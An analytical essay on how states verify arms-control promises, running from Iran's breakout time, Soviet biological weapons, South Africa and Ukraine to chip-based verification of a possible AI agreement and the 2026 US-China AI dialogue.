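Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb with the machines and material it already has. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limits that would raise its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for at least ten years.

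The negotiators chose the limits to produce that figure. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium. It reduced its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and agreed not to enrich above 3.67%. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium and filled the core with concrete.

A breakout time of one year gave other governments time to act. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, the agreement gave it at most 24 days to let inspectors in. If laboratory tests and diplomatic arguments then took another 60 days, other governments would still have had about nine months to respond. Those 84 days would have exceeded the old breakout time of two months.

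Breakout time doesn't include turning the uranium into a working weapon, which takes longer. It also doesn't account for uranium that a state might enrich at a secret plant. Inspectors were therefore to monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well, because a secret plant would need supplies from both.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. American defence intelligence estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in probably less than a week. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. These assessments could both be true, because one concerned capability and the other intention. Israel and the United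 States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, which suggests that a reassuring estimate of intentions counts for little when there is almost no time left to respond.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors, declarations or any equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

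The Soviet government helped negotiate the treaty. At about the time it joined, it was also setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Ayres and Klass tell courts to look at what a promisor was doing around the time of its promise, and by that test the Soviet promise was plainly insincere. But outsiders had almost no way to know this. They could infer nothing from the signature, since a state planning to cheat also had reason to sign, and Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for medical ones.

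The best early evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people can catch it by eating infected animals.

The Soviet state controlled the evidence that could have settled the question. The KGB confiscated hospital records, though two local pathologists hid tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the bacteria. After the Soviet collapse, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

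Direct evidence of what the government intended came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect. If 30,000 people worked in the programme throughout that time, that is one senior defector for about 420,000 person-years of work. The figure is crude, because most staff knew only their own part, but it suggests that a large secret won't necessarily leak quickly. An engineer at Larkfield can resign and telephone a regulator, whereas a Soviet scientist who talked risked prison or worse and could rarely leave the country.

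### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s and was working on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and technicians took the weapons apart before the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not reveal until March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

Before then, outsiders had reasons for suspicion but little proof. A Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and South Africa had refused for years to join the treaty. When it joined, a sceptic could reasonably have expected it to keep one or two bombs.

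The IAEA tested South Africa's declaration by working out how much highly enriched uranium the country could have produced. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's daily operating records with the declared amount. The figures didn't match at first, and inspectors reconciled them only after a long investigation. After de Klerk's announcement, South Africa let inspectors visit any relevant site, interview former staff and watch workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. Officials had already destroyed many of the weapons documents, but enough production records survived for this comparison. The IAEA found no sign that the inventory was incomplete or that the programme continued.

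This was good evidence that South Africa no longer had the means to break its promise quickly. The government's reasons for disarming were less clear. The war in Angola had ended, and some observers suspected that white leaders didn't want a future black government to inherit the bombs. Countries relying on South Africa's promise didn't need to worry about that possible motive, because it gave the government a reason to destroy every weapon.

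### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use or threaten force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads had left for Russia by June 1996.

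Officials could confirm that Ukraine was giving up its nuclear weapons by counting the warheads loaded onto trains. Ukraine could not have reversed this without building its own weapons industry. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders did not require it to hand over or dismantle anything, so inspectors had nothing to count. Russia could break the promise at any time, and did so when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

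Some evidence about the promise was available in 1994. Boris Yeltsin's government had accepted Ukraine's borders, but Russia's parliament had voted in 1993 to claim the Crimean port of Sevastopol. The vote showed that a later government might well want territory Yeltsin had renounced, but not that it would invade. American negotiators had also insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" might imply a duty to defend Ukraine. The memorandum provided only for consultations and, if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

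Yeltsin may have been sincere when he signed the Budapest Memorandum. If so, this is an example of the type shift problem from Patell and Guest's study of American restraint, in which a promise remains in force after the government that meant it has left office. Russian officials later claimed that their only obligation had been not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons, although the memorandum clearly covers borders and the use of force.

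Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear warheads in return for security assurances may have been reasonable. To keep them, it would have had to spend heavily on gaining control of them and maintaining them, while facing hostility from Moscow and Washington. But a state in its position should assume that such an assurance is unlikely to survive a change of government, and ask for something of lasting value in return for a step it can't reverse.

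### When inspection reveals too much

Inspection is useful, but states agree to little of it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that a state has to see much of what a rival's military is doing to be sure the rival is complying. That access may also show the state where the rival is weak and what to attack. The rival will then refuse inspection, even if it would gladly have kept the agreement.

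Suppose a treaty ending an arms race would benefit a state by 20 units, and its rival will sign only if inspections have at least a 50% chance of detecting a breach. Satellites alone would have a 20% chance, with a secrecy loss of 2 units for the state, so the rival would refuse. Unlimited access would have a 90% chance, but the secrecy loss would be 35, so the state would refuse. Both would accept an intermediate arrangement with a 55% chance and a secrecy loss of 15. If that loss were 25 instead, there would be no treaty, even if both sides were sincere.

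Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons in Iraq, whose ruler, Saddam Hussein, feared a coup or an American attack. They also learned about the organisations that protected him, some of which American and British aircraft bombed in December 1998. Iraq's obstruction looked like proof that it still had banned weapons, but the Americans found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A refusal to open up can therefore be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest state may have other secrets it needs to keep.

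During the Cold War, the Soviet Union rejected American proposals for inspection, calling them a cover for spying. The two powers mostly agreed to limit things they could count from satellites, such as missile silos. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger defence and business secrets while catching few cheats.

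Three cases are too few to show that this trade-off matters more than other obstacles, such as weak enforcement or domestic politics. States can also ease the trade-off. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams could check what left without touring everything inside.

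### Exchanging small steps

States can also limit how much each risks at a time. Suppose each of two rivals would gain 100 if the other disarmed and lose 80 by disarming itself, so each would gain 20 if both disarmed. If one disarms first, the other can avoid the loss of 80 by keeping its weapons. It will reciprocate only if it expects good relations afterwards to be worth at least 80.

If the two states instead disarm in ten steps, each a tenth of the size, the one that moves second can save only 8 by stopping at any step, so good relations worth a little more than 8 are enough to complete the exchange. But if nothing of value followed the last step, that step would fail and so, working backwards, would every earlier one, as in Selten's chain-store paradox.

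The Iranian nuclear negotiations began with a step-by-step exchange. Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium, which was enriched to about 20%, and received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments depended on how much of the dilution Iran had completed.

Ukraine had also agreed to carry out part of its bargain in instalments. In January 1994 it agreed to send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, while Russia supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations. That exchange worked because each side could hold back its next delivery if the other stopped. But respect for a border could not be delivered in instalments, and Ukraine had nothing more to withhold once the last warheads had left.

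Inspection can also proceed in small steps, which partly answers Coe and Vaynman. Each side might first open two or three of its less sensitive sites and see whether the other misused what it learned. If it did, the loss would be small but permanent, because the other side would keep the information. The method is weakest where one item matters more than all the rest. For example, a state that has given up 90% of its bombs but hidden a few is still a nuclear power.

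### What an AI agreement could check

AI inspectors would lack one of the main advantages nuclear inspectors have. When uranium leaves a plant, the plant has less of it, but a thief or a government can copy a model's weights without changing the original. Inspectors therefore could not repeat the IAEA's South Africa calculation for weights. Researchers have turned to AI chips instead, because governments can count them.

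Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments such as those of the United States and China could verify each other's compliance, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the problem into checking that a state's declared uses of chips are what it claims and making sure there are no undeclared ones.

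Chip accounting would address the second part. Each state would register who owns its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors would visit data centres to count a random sample. Cameras could then detect chips leaving. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up a registry in less than a year and that new chips would be fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, with no central record of them. Chips could instead report their own location by answering timed signals from servers around the world, but securing this system against a hostile state would take at least two years.

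Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so inspectors could account for chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose a banned training run needs 3 million, and inspectors confirm that 4.5 million went on permitted work. The centre passes because the remaining 2.7 million are too few for the banned run. But two such centres would have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which is enough, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country.

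They would also have to confirm the 4.5 million. One method is to rerun part of the declared work at a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Other methods are to tap the data passing between chips or measure the chips' electricity use. Both papers treat these methods as promising but unfinished. For example, a state could design a false workload to pass a partial rerun, and each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the monitoring equipment.

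Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. They are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The other three are features built into chips, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. It is unclear how well the first three work, because that depends on how many people would have to know about a violation and how loyal they are. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, kept its secret even though it had tens of thousands of staff.

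| Mechanism | Could states use it now? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, though finding existing chips would be slow | Chips that nobody registered |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes, if states allow access | Secret sites, and the purpose of the work |
| Location reports from chips | No, at least two years away | Chips with stolen identification keys |
| Checks on declared workloads | Only in limited forms; reliable versions need years of research | Disguised work, or work spread thinly across many sites |
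| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | A small or loyal group that keeps quiet |

Several imperfect checks can be more reliable together than any one alone. If three independent checks each missed a violation 40% of the time, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time. But a government that can silence its staff may also be able to coach them for interviews and falsify its chip registry, so the real figure would be higher.

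Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so the methods available today are the intrusive ones, which Coe and Vaynman would expect rivals to resist most. Baker and colleagues hope that secure devices will eventually check whether a rival's work complies without revealing anything else about the model or its data. They warn that monitoring without such devices could leak secrets or concentrate power, and that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

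Even flawless inspection would leave a version of the breakout problem. A state could comply for years, then expel the inspectors and begin the banned run on chips it already had. If the run needed 72 million chip-hours, it would take 30 days on 100,000 suitable chips and 300 days on 10,000. If other governments needed 84 days to detect and respond, as in the Iranian example, they would have enough time only if the state had the smaller number of chips.

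Limits on the number of chips in one place would therefore serve the same purpose as the limits on Iran's centrifuges. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which would hamper a large training run while letting people use finished models. More efficient training methods would shorten the breakout time, so the limits would need regular revision. Because training size is only a rough guide to danger, a state could comply with every limit and still build a dangerous model.

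### Where the US-China dialogue stood

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to none of these checks. At a summit in Washington that September, they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely.

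Even the short official U.S. and Chinese texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and promised another exchange by November. China's State Council called it AI and promised another exchange in November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing it would help both sides even if neither trusted the other, but it wouldn't let either test the other's models.

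Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

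A party relying on Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI could record few of its terms. The governments have not defined a major operation or said how much a human must do. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump favoured minimal safeguards on AI but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

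The two governments want different things from the talks. American officials present them as a way to reduce risk while staying ahead. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his administration tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. It is willing to continue the bilateral dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, a chip registry would have to cover more factories, including ones that only China could open to inspectors.

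The incident channel is the most concrete part of the arrangement, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, finds it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report. China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

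Agreeing to a channel for reporting AI accidents is weak evidence of good faith, because it requires almost no sacrifice. Using the channel could be much stronger evidence. Suppose Washington is 20% confident that Beijing means to be open about AI accidents, and Beijing then reports an embarrassing one that American intelligence had missed. If half of sincere governments would report such an accident and a tenth of insincere ones would, Washington's confidence should rise to about 56%. Beijing could draw the same conclusion from an American report.

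Such arrangements can also grow. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, added centres for exchanging nuclear warnings in 1987 and extended the centres' role to cyber incidents in 2013. But arrangements can also end, as when Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after invading Ukraine.

The United States and China had set their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear from public reports whether the round took place. Their armed forces held talks in November on crisis communication and avoiding unsafe encounters at sea. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that an accident-prevention memorandum was still unfinished, with Trump and Xi due to meet again within days.
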